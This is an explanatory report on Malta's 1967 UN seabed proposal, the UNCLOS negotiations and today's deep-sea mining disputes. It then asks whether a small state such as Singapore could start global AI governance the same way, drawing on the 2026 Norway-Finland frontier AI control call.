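# Arvid Pardo's 1967 UN seabed speech as a model for small states launching AI governance

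## What Pardo proposed in 1967 and how Malta put it on the agenda

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the deep ocean floor should belong to no state and that an international agency should manage it, with poor countries as the main beneficiaries. Malta had been independent for three years and was among the smallest members of the UN. The negotiations that followed led to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), adopted in 1982 and in force since 1994. The convention remade ocean law, and some people now ask whether a small state could start global governance of artificial intelligence in the same way.

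Pardo wanted the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, meaning the ocean floor that no coastal state controls, to be treated as the common heritage of mankind. Under this principle, an area or resource belongs to humanity as a whole, so no state may claim it and states manage its use jointly for everyone's benefit. This part of the seabed, which UNCLOS calls "the Area", had no clear boundary in 1967.

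### A boundary that moved with technology

Governments took little interest in owning the ocean floor until they could extract something from it. In 1945 the United States had the technology to do so, and President Harry Truman proclaimed American jurisdiction over the resources of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from the coast to where the floor drops off. Other states followed, some with far larger claims. In 1958 a UN conference in Geneva turned the practice into a treaty, the Convention on the Continental Shelf, which took effect in 1964.

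The 1958 convention gave each coastal state sovereign rights over the adjacent seabed to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that to wherever the depth "admits of the exploitation of the natural resources". This second limit, known as the exploitability test, made the legal boundary depend on engineering, so a new drilling rig or submersible could push the boundary outwards without a new treaty.

Lawyers disagreed about how far this went. Some argued from the word "adjacent" that the convention did not cover the deep ocean floor. The Japanese jurist Shigeru Oda read the text literally and concluded that all the submerged land in the world was continental shelf, which opposite coastal states would eventually divide along the midway line. On that reading, the states governing Guam, the Azores and Clipperton Island would acquire enormous tracts of ocean floor. Practice was moving towards the wider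 view. The US Department of the Interior held that it could grant leases as far out to sea as technology could cope with the depth, and the United States had already leased tracts under several hundred fathoms of water.

### The speech

Pardo set out these disagreements himself, in an address of more than three hours to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and security. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967) is the official record of the morning half. He argued that technology was making the deep ocean floor accessible while the law rewarded whoever got there first, so states would race to occupy it, in a scramble for sovereign rights larger than the colonial scramble for Asia and Africa. He told poorer coastal states that any hope of gaining from a division of the ocean floor was an "utter illusion". Technologically advanced countries,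 he said, would not leave rich deposits alone just because a state unable to mine them had theoretical jurisdiction.

To show that the seabed was worth racing for, Pardo cited manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor. His figures came from John Mero's 1965 book, *The Mineral Resources of the Sea*. Mero estimated that the nodules in the Pacific alone held 7.9 billion tons of copper, enough for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years for known reserves on land. The nickel would last 150,000 years and the manganese 400,000, compared with 100 years for each on land. Mero also thought that a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for about $28.50 and recover metal worth between $40 and $100.

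Pardo called this calculation conservative, but it was not. Mero quoted estimates of 90 billion to 1.7 trillion tons for the total weight of Pacific nodules, and the calculation's figure for manganese alone, 358 billion tons, is about four times the lowest of them. The large-scale mining that Pardo expected within a decade did not happen. In 1967, though, almost every delegation had reason to think about the numbers. States without the technology could see a fortune going to others. Pardo warned states that depended on exporting copper or cobalt that unrestricted mining of the nodules would cap the price of what they sold.

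Pardo admitted that he would have preferred to avoid discussing military uses of the seabed, but he expected them to weigh heavily, perhaps decisively, with some governments. Nuclear-armed submarines kept the balance of terror stable because an enemy could not find and destroy them in a first strike. Tracking devices on the ocean floor, which already existed, threatened to reveal where they were. Pardo also foresaw anti-missile systems on undersea mountain ranges and mobile missile launchers near the bottom. The owner of any such installation would need to protect it against spying and would start closing the surrounding sea to others, restricting the traditional freedom of navigation. He also spoke at length about radioactive waste, having found no binding international limits on dumping it in the deep sea.

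Pardo's remedy was an international agency that would assume jurisdiction "not as a sovereign, but as a trustee for all countries", with wide powers to regulate, supervise and control all activities on the ocean floor. A trustee in law looks after property for the benefit of others and may not treat it as its own. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, a campaigner for world government who became Pardo's ally soon after the speech, quoted this passage in her introduction to *The Common Heritage* (1975), a collection of his UN statements.

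### Neither ownerless nor open to all

Pardo's principle differs from two older legal categories for things that no state owns. Buttigieg (2016), in *Arvid Pardo*, traces them through the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who in 1609 used a distinction from Roman law to defend the freedom of the seas. A state can acquire ownerless territory (*res nullius*) by discovering and effectively occupying it. A commons (*res communis*) stays open to every user, and nobody can acquire it. Grotius classed the sea as a commons, and so denied Spain and Portugal any right to shut others out of the Pacific and Indian Oceans.

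If the seabed is ownerless, the first state to effectively occupy a field of nodules can own it. If the seabed is a commons, no state can own the field, but a company with the right ship is not required to share what it brings up. Everyone has the same freedom to mine on paper, but this favours those with the equipment. Under the common heritage principle, the company would have to follow rules set by the trustee, and part of the proceeds would go to countries that had sent no ship.

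Pardo developed the principle over the next few years. In a 1968 address he called it a new legal principle that entailed peaceful use only, access for all who share in the heritage, regulation to conserve it, responsibility for misuse, and equitable distribution of the benefits. At a seminar in 1970 he explained that he avoided the phrase "common property" because property in the Roman tradition includes the right to misuse what one owns, and because the word draws attention to extracting resources at the expense of everything else. In her introduction to Pardo, Mann Borgese reports his view that the common heritage gives a right to use but not to own, and that it obliges the international community to manage all uses and to hand the heritage on.

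UNCLOS contains recognisably the same principle. *Summary report, 25 February* (2019), from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, lists its elements: no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area or its resources, activities there must benefit humankind as a whole, the Area must be used peacefully, and states must share the economic benefits equitably.

### Getting it onto the agenda

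The UN was already slowly studying the subject. In March 1966 its Economic and Social Council asked the Secretary-General for a survey of the resources beyond the continental shelf and the techniques for exploiting them. In December the General Assembly asked for a wider survey of marine science, to be prepared with the help of a small group of experts in time for its 1968 session. Pardo complained that these resolutions mentioned everything except "the basic political problem" of who would control the ocean floor.

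Buttigieg, relying on a book by Daniel Massa, writes that Malta's prime minister, George Borg Olivier, had asked the philosopher and priest Peter Serracino Inglott what a small nation could do for peace at the UN. Serracino Inglott found it hard to suggest anything concrete until Pardo began sending drafts, memos and dossiers on the seabed from New York. Pardo had read Mero's book and was thinking about revenue for poor countries, while Serracino Inglott was thinking about *Pacem in Terris*, the 1963 encyclical in which Pope John XXIII called for an international authority to serve the common good.

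Pardo had worked for the UN from 1946 until he became Malta's first permanent representative in 1964, and for thirteen of those years he dealt with colonial territories. One of his first proposals as ambassador, to streamline the UN's economic and social programmes, led to a new committee whose work disappointed him. Another, a resolution to publicise the international arms trade, failed by two votes. According to Mann Borgese, he knew that a small nation could have more effect in a new field that the big powers had not yet occupied.

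On 17 August 1967 Malta sent the Secretary-General a diplomatic note, the Permanent Mission of Malta to the United Nations' *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda* (1967). The Assembly's rules of procedure let a member state propose an extra agenda item in this way, with an explanatory memorandum. Malta's memorandum took up less than two pages. It declared that the time had come to treat the seabed as "a common heritage of mankind" and listed four principles for a treaty:

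- No state may appropriate the seabed beyond national jurisdiction.
- States must explore it consistently with the UN Charter.
- Its use must safeguard the interests of mankind, and the net financial benefits must go primarily to the development of poor countries.
- It must remain reserved for peaceful purposes in perpetuity.

The trustee agency was already there, in the final paragraph.

Prime Minister Borg Olivier then supported the request himself. In his speech to the full Assembly on 6 October, he argued for the orderly exploitation of the ocean floor and said that poor countries should benefit from it too (Koechler, 2025, *Introductory Remarks*).

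Some of the early resistance came from states that might have looked like natural allies. When the General Committee, which handles the Assembly's agenda, discussed whether to include the item, Chile and other Latin American members questioned Pardo about its scope. Chile's delegate recalled in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1526th Meeting* (1967) that they wanted to be sure the proposal covered only areas beyond national jurisdiction, and that Pardo's answers removed the doubt. Before the item reached the First Committee, its title also changed from the "Declaration and treaty" Malta had requested to an "Examination of the question", a much smaller commitment for undecided governments.

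The item aroused suspicion in Washington. Pardo opened his speech by reading out questions from a member of the House of Representatives, who wanted to know why Malta had made a premature proposal, whether it was acting as a sounding board for the British, and why there was any rush. The congressman thought existing law was reasonable and feared that new legal barriers would deter investment. Pardo answered that Malta lived by the sea that surrounded it, that nobody had prompted its government to make the proposal, and that it had drafted the text without advice from other countries. He explained the rush by saying that governments ought to consider the matter before events became irreversible.

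The claim of complete independence needs some qualification, because Pardo fitted the agenda item to what the great powers would tolerate. His long-term aim covered the oceans as a whole, but Mann Borgese writes that he confined the item to the seabed because private talks with members of several delegations, which she does not name, had shown him that the great powers would rule out anything wider. This is different from another state prompting Malta, which is what the congressman suspected.

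Pardo ended his speech by asking the committee's chairman to arrange a working group to draft a resolution. By 13 November twenty delegations had asked to join, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, and the group remained open to others. Forty speakers had signed up for the debate. France congratulated Malta but warned that the subject was less new than it looked, since disarmament talks and the existing law of the sea already covered parts of it. It wanted a preparatory group to start with definitions. Nigeria was more supportive and endorsed collective exploitation of the seabed for the benefit of the world community, though it too worried that a new body might duplicate the work of others. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all pressed for careful study before anything else.

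Four months after Malta requested a treaty, the Assembly agreed to a study instead. Japan's delegate, who had served in the working group, told the UN General Assembly's First Committee how difficult it had been to reach a compromise text. According to the record of the UN General Assembly (1967) for 8 December, the chairman proposed a temporary committee of thirty members, again including the states with the most advanced technology. Mann Borgese gives the number as thirty-five once the committee had formed. That December, the UN General Assembly asked the committee to prepare a study for the following year's session, including a survey of existing agreements and of what UN bodies were already doing. Pardo thanked his colleagues for their cooperation.

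A year later the Assembly made the committee permanent, with forty-two members, and by 1973 it had ninety-one. The United States and the Soviet Union took the military question to the disarmament committee in Geneva, where their proposals resulted in a 1971 treaty against placing nuclear weapons on the seabed. In 1970 the Assembly declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction was the common heritage of mankind, and called a conference for 1973 on the law of the sea as a whole.

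### Whose idea was it?

Popular accounts give Pardo sole credit. *Malta's one man 'think tank'* (Loftus, 1970) did so in New Scientist early in the talks, and *How one Maltese diplomat gave the world the law of the sea*, by Malta's foreign ministry, still does. Mann Borgese wrote that Pardo had set the conference in motion "almost single-handedly".

Much of the proposal's content was in circulation before August 1967. Buttigieg notes that an American ambassador, James Roosevelt, suggested at the UN in 1965 that what people found beneath the sea might serve "international benefit". In July 1966 President Lyndon Johnson said that the deep seas and the ocean bottom must remain "the legacy of all human beings". Johnson and Pardo shared the premise that the ocean floor was a legacy for everyone, so Buttigieg's description of their ideas as diametrically opposed seems too strong. Malta's proposal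 added a treaty, an agency and a rule about who should get the money.

Even the phrase "common heritage" was not Pardo's own. Buttigieg says the diplomat A. A. Cocca used it earlier, and Pardo himself read the First Committee a July 1967 resolution that called the high seas "the common heritage of all mankind". In that resolution the World Peace Through Law Conference, a gathering of more than 2,000 lawyers and judges, also urged the General Assembly to proclaim UN jurisdiction over the seabed beyond the continental shelf. Pardo then cited other experts who favoured an international authority with the power to collect royalties. These precedents make it hard to accept Buttigieg's claim that international management was the new element Pardo introduced.

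Earlier in 1967, the Soviet Union had proposed that the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, a scientific body under UNESCO, draft a convention on mining the high seas. On 27 October, five days before Pardo spoke, the commission agreed only to a working group on the legal side of scientific research. Pardo suggested that some delegations may have thought mining law was beyond the competence of a purely scientific organisation.

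Historians have begun to treat the heroic account of Pardo's role with caution. In *Elisabeth Mann Borgese and the Law of the Sea*, Meyer (2022) asks in a section heading whether Pardo really did it single-handedly, and titles part of her conclusion "The Time Was Ripe". In a foreword to the book, the historian Helen Rozwadowski observes that participants and lawyers tend to tell the story as a path towards its known outcome. Mann Borgese was a participant. Rozwadowski also writes that Pardo's proposal "rekindled" negotiations that had begun at the 1958 conference and continued, without much success, at a second in 1960. On that account, Malta restarted a stalled process and gave it a new subject.

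As a UN member, Malta could propose an item for the General Assembly's agenda, whereas the lawyers' conference could only recommend a proclamation to the Assembly. Malta proposed its item within weeks of the conference's resolution.

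## What became of the proposal: the 1982 convention, the 1994 revision and seabed mining today

The committee that grew out of Malta's agenda item soon faced the possibility that companies would start mining before states agreed on rules. On 15 December 1969 the General Assembly voted 62 to 28 for a moratorium, with 28 abstentions. Resolution 2574 D declared that states and companies must not exploit the seabed beyond national jurisdiction until an international regime existed, and that nobody should recognise a claim to any part of it. Most of the states able to mine voted against or abstained. Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind members, and the United States never accepted the moratorium as legally binding.

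A year later, on 17 December 1970, the Assembly came much closer to agreement when it adopted Resolution 2749, the Declaration of Principles, by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, while the Soviet Union and its allies abstained. The declaration made the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind, ruled out ownership by states or persons, and called for a treaty to set up an international regime. It left the precise limits of this area "yet to be determined", which probably made it easier to vote for, since a government could endorse the principle and still plan to claim more of the seabed.

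### How the conference outgrew Malta's item

In 1969 Malta proposed asking governments whether they wanted a conference to define where national jurisdiction ended. Other delegations amended the text until it also covered territorial waters, fishing and the high seas, and the conference that the Assembly scheduled for 1973 was just as broad. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted free passage for their navies through straits, many of which would fall inside territorial waters if the usual limit moved from three miles to twelve. Several Latin American states wanted recognition of their 200-mile claims. Governments could trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another, and the seabed became one part of a larger negotiation.

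Pardo himself favoured a broad treaty. In August 1971 Malta submitted a draft covering all of "ocean space". It would have given coastal states a 200-mile belt and put international institutions in charge of everything beyond it, including the water and the fish. The draft won little support. Malta's Labour Party, led by Dom Mintoff, had won the election that June, and the new government replaced Pardo as permanent representative by the end of the year. He moved to research and teaching in the United States.

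Malta would have struggled to steer the negotiations even with Pardo as its representative. The conference opened in December 1973, drew more than 150 states and went through eleven sessions. Developing countries negotiated as a bloc, the Group of 77, which by then had over a hundred members. Delegates agreed to seek consensus on a single package before taking any vote, so the seabed rules depended on deals about fishing, straits and continental shelves, in which Malta had little to offer.

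The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, after the United States asked for a vote. The United States voted against it, as did Israel, Turkey and Venezuela, but those three had reasons unrelated to seabed mining. Britain, West Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union abstained.

### What Part XI promised

Part XI of UNCLOS governs mining in the Area. Article 136 states the common heritage principle. Article 137 rules out national claims and bars states, companies and individuals from appropriating any part of the Area. All rights in the resources belong to mankind as a whole, and a new body, the International Seabed Authority, acts on its behalf. Article 140 requires particular regard for developing states and requires the Authority to arrange equitable sharing of the proceeds. "Resources" here means only minerals, so these provisions do not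 cover fish or the rest of Pardo's ocean space.

Developing countries had wanted the Authority to do all the mining itself, while industrialised states wanted it to do little more than issue licences. The compromise, which US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger promoted in 1976, allowed mining both by the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, and by states and companies under contract. An applicant had to identify an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would then keep one half for the Enterprise or for developing countries and leave the other to the applicant. Since the applicant could not know which half it would get, it had no reason to offer a bad one.

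Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Contractors had to supply it with their mining technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the equivalent on the open market. Contractors also owed the Authority $1 million a year until production began, and then larger payments based on output or profit. A formula tied to world demand for nickel capped seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

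### Why the United States refused

When Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, many negotiators thought they had nearly finished. He ordered a review of the whole text, and on 9 July 1982 he announced that the United States would not sign. He accepted most of the convention, including its rules on navigation, but objected to Part XI.

His commercial complaints were that companies would have to hand over private technology and that future miners had no assured access to sites. He also objected that national liberation movements might share in the revenue, and that the United States would not have a say in the Authority that matched its interests. Finally, a review conference, due fifteen years after commercial mining began, could adopt amendments that would bind the country without its consent. The US constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so any president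 would have found it hard to defend letting amendments take effect this way.

The United States already had an alternative. According to AMTI's *Between Rocks and a Hard Place*, Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, before the negotiations ended, and the government issued four exploration licences under it in 1984. Britain, France, West Germany and other industrialised states passed similar laws and arranged with the United States to avoid overlapping sites. In March 1983 Reagan also proclaimed a 200-mile economic zone, so the United States gained one of the convention's largest benefits for coastal states without joining it.

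### What the 1994 Agreement changed

The convention needed sixty ratifications and did not reach that number until November 1993. Nearly all came from developing countries, and Malta itself ratified only that May. The convention would take effect twelve months after the sixtieth ratification, and without the rich states its poorer members would have to pay for the Authority. The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks on a compromise since 1990. Metal prices had fallen and mining looked distant, so developing countries were giving up less by compromising than they would have in 1982.

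On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the 1994 Agreement by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Formally it implements Part XI, but it prevails wherever the two conflict, and it conceded most of what Reagan had asked for:

- **Voting:** The Authority's 36-member Council now votes partly by groups, and a majority within one group can block a decision. The main consumers of the metals and the main investors in seabed mining have four seats each, so three states in either group can stop a measure. The Agreement also guarantees a Council seat to the state that had the largest economy in 1994, which means the United States.
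- **Access:** The Council must approve an application that its technical commission recommends, unless two-thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every group, reject it.
- **The Enterprise:** States no longer have to finance its first mine. It must begin with joint ventures and follow the same rules as other miners.
- **Technology:** The compulsory transfer is gone. The Enterprise and developing countries must buy what they need on the open market or obtain it through joint ventures.
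- **Production:** The cap is gone, and rules against subsidies replace it. Countries that lose income from mining on land may receive help from a fund, which depends on the Authority having money to spare.
- **Payments:** The $1 million annual fee and the detailed payment schedule are gone. Future rates must be in the range that miners pay on land.
- **Amendments:** The review conference can no longer impose changes on states that reject them.

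The 1994 agreement left Articles 136, 137 and 140 and the reserved sites unchanged. Developing countries kept the common heritage principle and the International Seabed Authority, but gave up most of the provisions in Part XI that would have transferred money and technology to them.

UNCLOS entered into force on 16 November 1994, 27 years after Pardo's speech. Germany joined just before that date. Italy, France, Japan, Britain, China, Russia and the European Union followed by 1998, and Canada joined in 2003.

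President Bill Clinton signed the 1994 Agreement and sent it to the Senate together with the convention in October 1994. The Senate's foreign relations committee backed them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, enough to defeat a treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026), some members of Congress have questioned whether an international organisation should regulate a commercial activity and distribute the revenue from it. Redrafting Part XI to meet that objection would mean abandoning the common heritage principle.

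### A smaller Area

While the negotiators argued over how to manage the Area, they agreed to make it much smaller. UNCLOS gives every coastal state an exclusive economic zone, in which it controls the fish, oil and minerals out to 200 nautical miles. Where the continental shelf extends further, the state also controls the seabed there, usually up to 350 miles from the coast. Economic zones cover more than a third of the ocean and contain most of the fish catch and nearly all the known offshore oil and gas. The Area covers roughly half of the ocean floor, but it would have covered more than nine-tenths if national jurisdiction had stopped at a depth of 200 metres.

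Rich countries gained a great deal from the 200-mile zones, and France, the United States and Australia have some of the largest. But rich countries did not impose the zones on other states. In May 1970 President Richard Nixon had proposed that all states give up their seabed claims beyond a depth of 200 metres. Coastal states would have acted as trustees for the outer shelf, and part of the royalties would have gone to poor countries. Latin American and African coastal states were among those pressing hardest for 200 miles instead. Even Malta's 1971 draft had accepted 200 miles, though it would have placed everything beyond that line under international management.

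| What Pardo sought in 1967 | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No national claims | Article 137 forbids them, but only in the smaller Area |
| Peaceful use only | In the convention, though major navies read it as allowing military surveillance |
| An international agency over all seabed activities | The Authority, whose powers cover minerals |
| Revenue for poorer countries, which he put at $6 billion a year by 1975 | None from mining, and no agreed formula for sharing it |
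| An area starting close to shore | Roughly half of the ocean floor |

A trace of Pardo's revenue plan survives in the rules for seabed under national jurisdiction. Under Article 82, a state that extracts minerals from its continental shelf beyond 200 miles must pay a share of their value through the Authority after five years, and that share rises to 7 per cent. Developing countries that import the mineral are exempt.

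Pardo was disappointed with the convention. He titled a 1983 essay on it "An Opportunity Lost", and a remark often attributed to him is that the common heritage had shrunk to "a few fish and a little seaweed". The remark is too harsh as a description of the treaty's text, since most of the nodules that had caused the excitement lie in the Area, but it is fairer as a judgement on wealth, because coastal states got the resources that anyone could profitably extract in 1982.

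### Seabed mining in late 2026

Nobody has mined the deep seabed on a commercial scale, and no company has applied for the Authority's permission to do so, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. The Authority, based in Jamaica, has more than 170 member states. It has issued 31 exploration contracts since 2001, but ordinarily cannot issue mining contracts until it finishes the rules for mining.

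The Authority began drafting those rules in 2014 and missed its own deadline of 2020. In 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru, which sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, invoked a clause in the 1994 Agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish. The Authority missed that deadline too, and another in 2025. Its Council failed again to finish the rules in July 2026 and will resume work in March 2027. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) lists some unresolved points, including how to share the benefits and whether the rules should cover only nodules or other deposits as well.

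Part of the delay comes from a dispute about whether to mine at all. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) counts 46 countries that want a moratorium or a precautionary pause because scientists know little about deep-sea life. Some delegates also expected mining to earn the Authority little money, from which it would have to help countries whose mines on land lost business. The Enterprise has an interim director-general but does not operate a mine.

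On 24 April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to speed up licences and permits for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction under the 1980 act. Two of the licences from 1984 remain in force, with extensions to June 2027. By April 2026 NOAA had reportedly received more than ten new applications. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the nodule-rich stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, companies hold or seek areas under US law equal to about half the area the Authority has designated for mining there, according to The Maritime Executive. Some of these areas overlap with the Authority's existing contracts, and some with sites it holds in reserve for developing countries.

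The Metals Company's subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority, while its US arm has asked NOAA for permission to explore and mine many of the same areas. In July 2026 the US delegation told the Authority that the United States had approved no applications. NOAA has since certified the company's exploration application, a step short of granting a licence, and conservation groups sued over the certification in September (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The United States also auctioned leases near American Samoa that month (Mulkey, *How the courts could still sink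 Trump’s deep-sea mining plans*, 2026), but these are separate because they lie in US waters.

The 1980 act disclaims any US sovereignty over the deep seabed. It treats mining there as a freedom of the high seas, which is close to the older idea of a commons open to anyone with the equipment. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 article by James Kraska, who argues that the United States has objected to Part XI so persistently that Part XI does not bind it even as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, has warned to the contrary that unilateral mining would violate international law. The Authority's own staff have nevertheless drafted a request asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal whether the ban on appropriation has become customary law.

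Other states have so far responded mainly with statements. At the July 2026 session, members reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining in the Area. Russia accused the United States of threatening the common heritage principle. China supported going to the chamber in principle and suggested asking what measures states could take in response.

The Authority has moved cautiously against the companies too. In 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether The Metals Company's subsidiaries were breaching their contracts, and two of them took the matter to the chamber. It was the chamber's first contentious case, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July 2026 the chamber let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to respect the companies' right to due process. That month the Council found that one of the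 two met the criteria for renewal and extended its exploration contract by five years.

When the Authority's Assembly elected new Council members in July, Italy took its seat on the understanding that it would give it up if the United States joined. Members could not agree on the request to the chamber, and Singapore regretted that the draft had circulated too late for them to refine the questions. They decided to continue drafting between sessions, with Malta as facilitator, and return to it in July 2027.

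## Can a small state open negotiations on AI?

Malta succeeded in starting negotiations, whatever one thinks of the treaty that came out of them. Reconstructed step by step, the argument that a small state could do the same for AI has four premises:

1. Any member of the UN can propose an item for the General Assembly's agenda.
2. Each member has one vote there, so small states can build a majority.
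3. Other governments trust a proposal more when it comes from a state with no leading AI company.
4. An early proposal shapes the bargaining that follows.

Any state can use the procedure, and a proposal may well win enough votes. The claims about trust and timing are harder to defend, because governments were already discussing AI at the UN when a small state first suggested a treaty comparable in ambition to Pardo's.

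### Singapore's proposal

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention sets general duties and institutions first and leaves detailed rules to later agreements. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, compares the proposed convention to the UN's climate convention.

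Balakrishnan wanted rigorous testing before companies deploy a system, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. He also said that the world might need an institution for AI, and gave the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models. The ITU sets technical standards so that networks can connect, while the IAEA also sends inspectors into nuclear plants. He named one function for the new institution, setting common technical standards, which is the less intrusive part of the IAEA's work. He added that all states should have a meaningful stake in the arrangement, including those without advanced models or much money.

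Balakrishnan had three dangers in mind: people losing control of autonomous systems, rogue actors using AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption. But he thought it was too late to call for a halt, because the United States and China are rivals and companies that already have frontier models stand to make a great deal of money. Those reasons also count against strict safeguards, which would slow the same companies down and cost them money. Balakrishnan's answer was that rules give people the confidence to move faster, much as good brakes let a driver use a powerful engine. That argument may persuade a government worried about accidents, but it is less likely to persuade one that expects to lose a race. The seabed negotiators did try a halt, but the 1969 moratorium had little support among the states able to mine.

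Two Singaporeans have concluded law of the sea talks that others had begun. Tommy Koh, Singapore's ambassador, became president of the UNCLOS conference in 1981 and saw it through to the signing of the convention in December 1982. Rena Lee presided over the talks that produced the 2023 treaty on marine life in the high seas. Balakrishnan linked the law of the sea to AI only loosely. At an Asia Society discussion that week, he asked whether the world needed a UN convention on AI and cited the climate and law of the sea negotiations as hard but worth holding, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). In the Assembly he raised UNCLOS separately, as law that serves everyone's interests, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore makes case for multilateralism at UN General Assembly* (2026). Neither report mentions Koh or Pardo, and the precedent he had in mind was probably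 the long negotiation rather than Malta's part in starting it.

As of early December 2026, Singapore does not appear to have followed the speech with a draft treaty or a request for an agenda item. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework in his address to the Assembly.

### The call led by Norway and Finland

Earlier the same week, Singapore had joined a larger initiative, a joint statement that Norway and Finland launched on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, signed it at the launch, as did the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported 21 countries the next day, and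 Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 by 25 September. The United States and China had not signed.

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The statement does not mention a treaty and leaves the thresholds undefined, so Garekar overstates it in describing it as a call for binding international oversight.

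Both initiatives therefore ask governments to explore an issue. Malta asked for a declaration and a treaty in 1967, but other delegations reduced this to an "examination of the question". The 2026 sponsors asked only for exploration from the start, which made signatures easier to collect but left them less to concede in negotiations.

### Proposing an item and winning a vote

Malta's route is still open. Any UN member can ask the General Assembly to add a supplementary item to its agenda up to thirty days before a regular session begins. After that, an item must be important and urgent, and a majority must agree to add it. A timely request can still fail, because the General Committee makes a recommendation and the Assembly then decides. For more than a decade from 1993, some of Taiwan's small allies requested an item on its participation in the UN, and China's supporters kept it off the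 agenda every time.

An AI item would probably avoid that fate, because many governments want to discuss the subject. Singapore may not need a new item, since it could submit a draft resolution under an existing one that covers digital technology. A speech in the general debate neither proposes an agenda item nor submits a draft resolution, so nothing obliges the delegations that heard Singapore's idea to respond to it.

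Small states' numbers at the UN seem to favour them. Singapore convenes the Forum of Small States, an informal group it founded at the UN in 1992. Teo (2026), in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, told a meeting on AI governance that the forum has about 108 members; the UN has 193. Singapore's ambassador told the General Assembly that a large majority of its members are small states (Gafoor, 2026, in *Statement by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor, Permanent Representative to the UN*). But the forum is for exchanging views and does not vote as a bloc. Its members include rich and poor countries, and allies of both Washington and Beijing.

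A vote on 25 November 2026 showed that an AI resolution can divide UN members. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI in development. The United States objected that the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks began there.

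Norway, which had launched the September call with Finland, voted against. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described their objections as mainly procedural. Most of the opponents named in the report do not build frontier AI, so the vote did not simply divide the states that make the technology from the rest. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful role in making the rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the UN's next round of AI talks. A small state seeking a majority would have to address that complaint, since delegations that cannot afford to attend get little benefit from an equal vote.

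The Russian draft still passed, which supports the premise about votes in a narrow sense. But the seabed record suggests that the size and make-up of a majority matter more than whether a resolution passes. The moratorium passed on a divided vote and changed little, while the 1970 declaration met no opposition and became the basis for a treaty.

A small state can still gain from choosing the Assembly over a forum that requires consensus. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which makes decisions by consensus. In November 2026 its 128 parties pledged to develop new rules within two years, a result watered down after opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel, according to CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026). Those three could not have blocked an Assembly resolution on their own.

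### Does it help to have no AI company?

There is a case for trusting an outsider to propose limits on frontier models. If the United States proposed one, China would look for the American advantage in it, and the United States would treat a Chinese proposal the same way. Singapore has no company competing to build these models. Balakrishnan (2025), in *Statement by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*, introduced his country to the Security Council as "a tiny city state". A year later he said that Southeast Asia was unlikely to compete with the two powers in frontier models.

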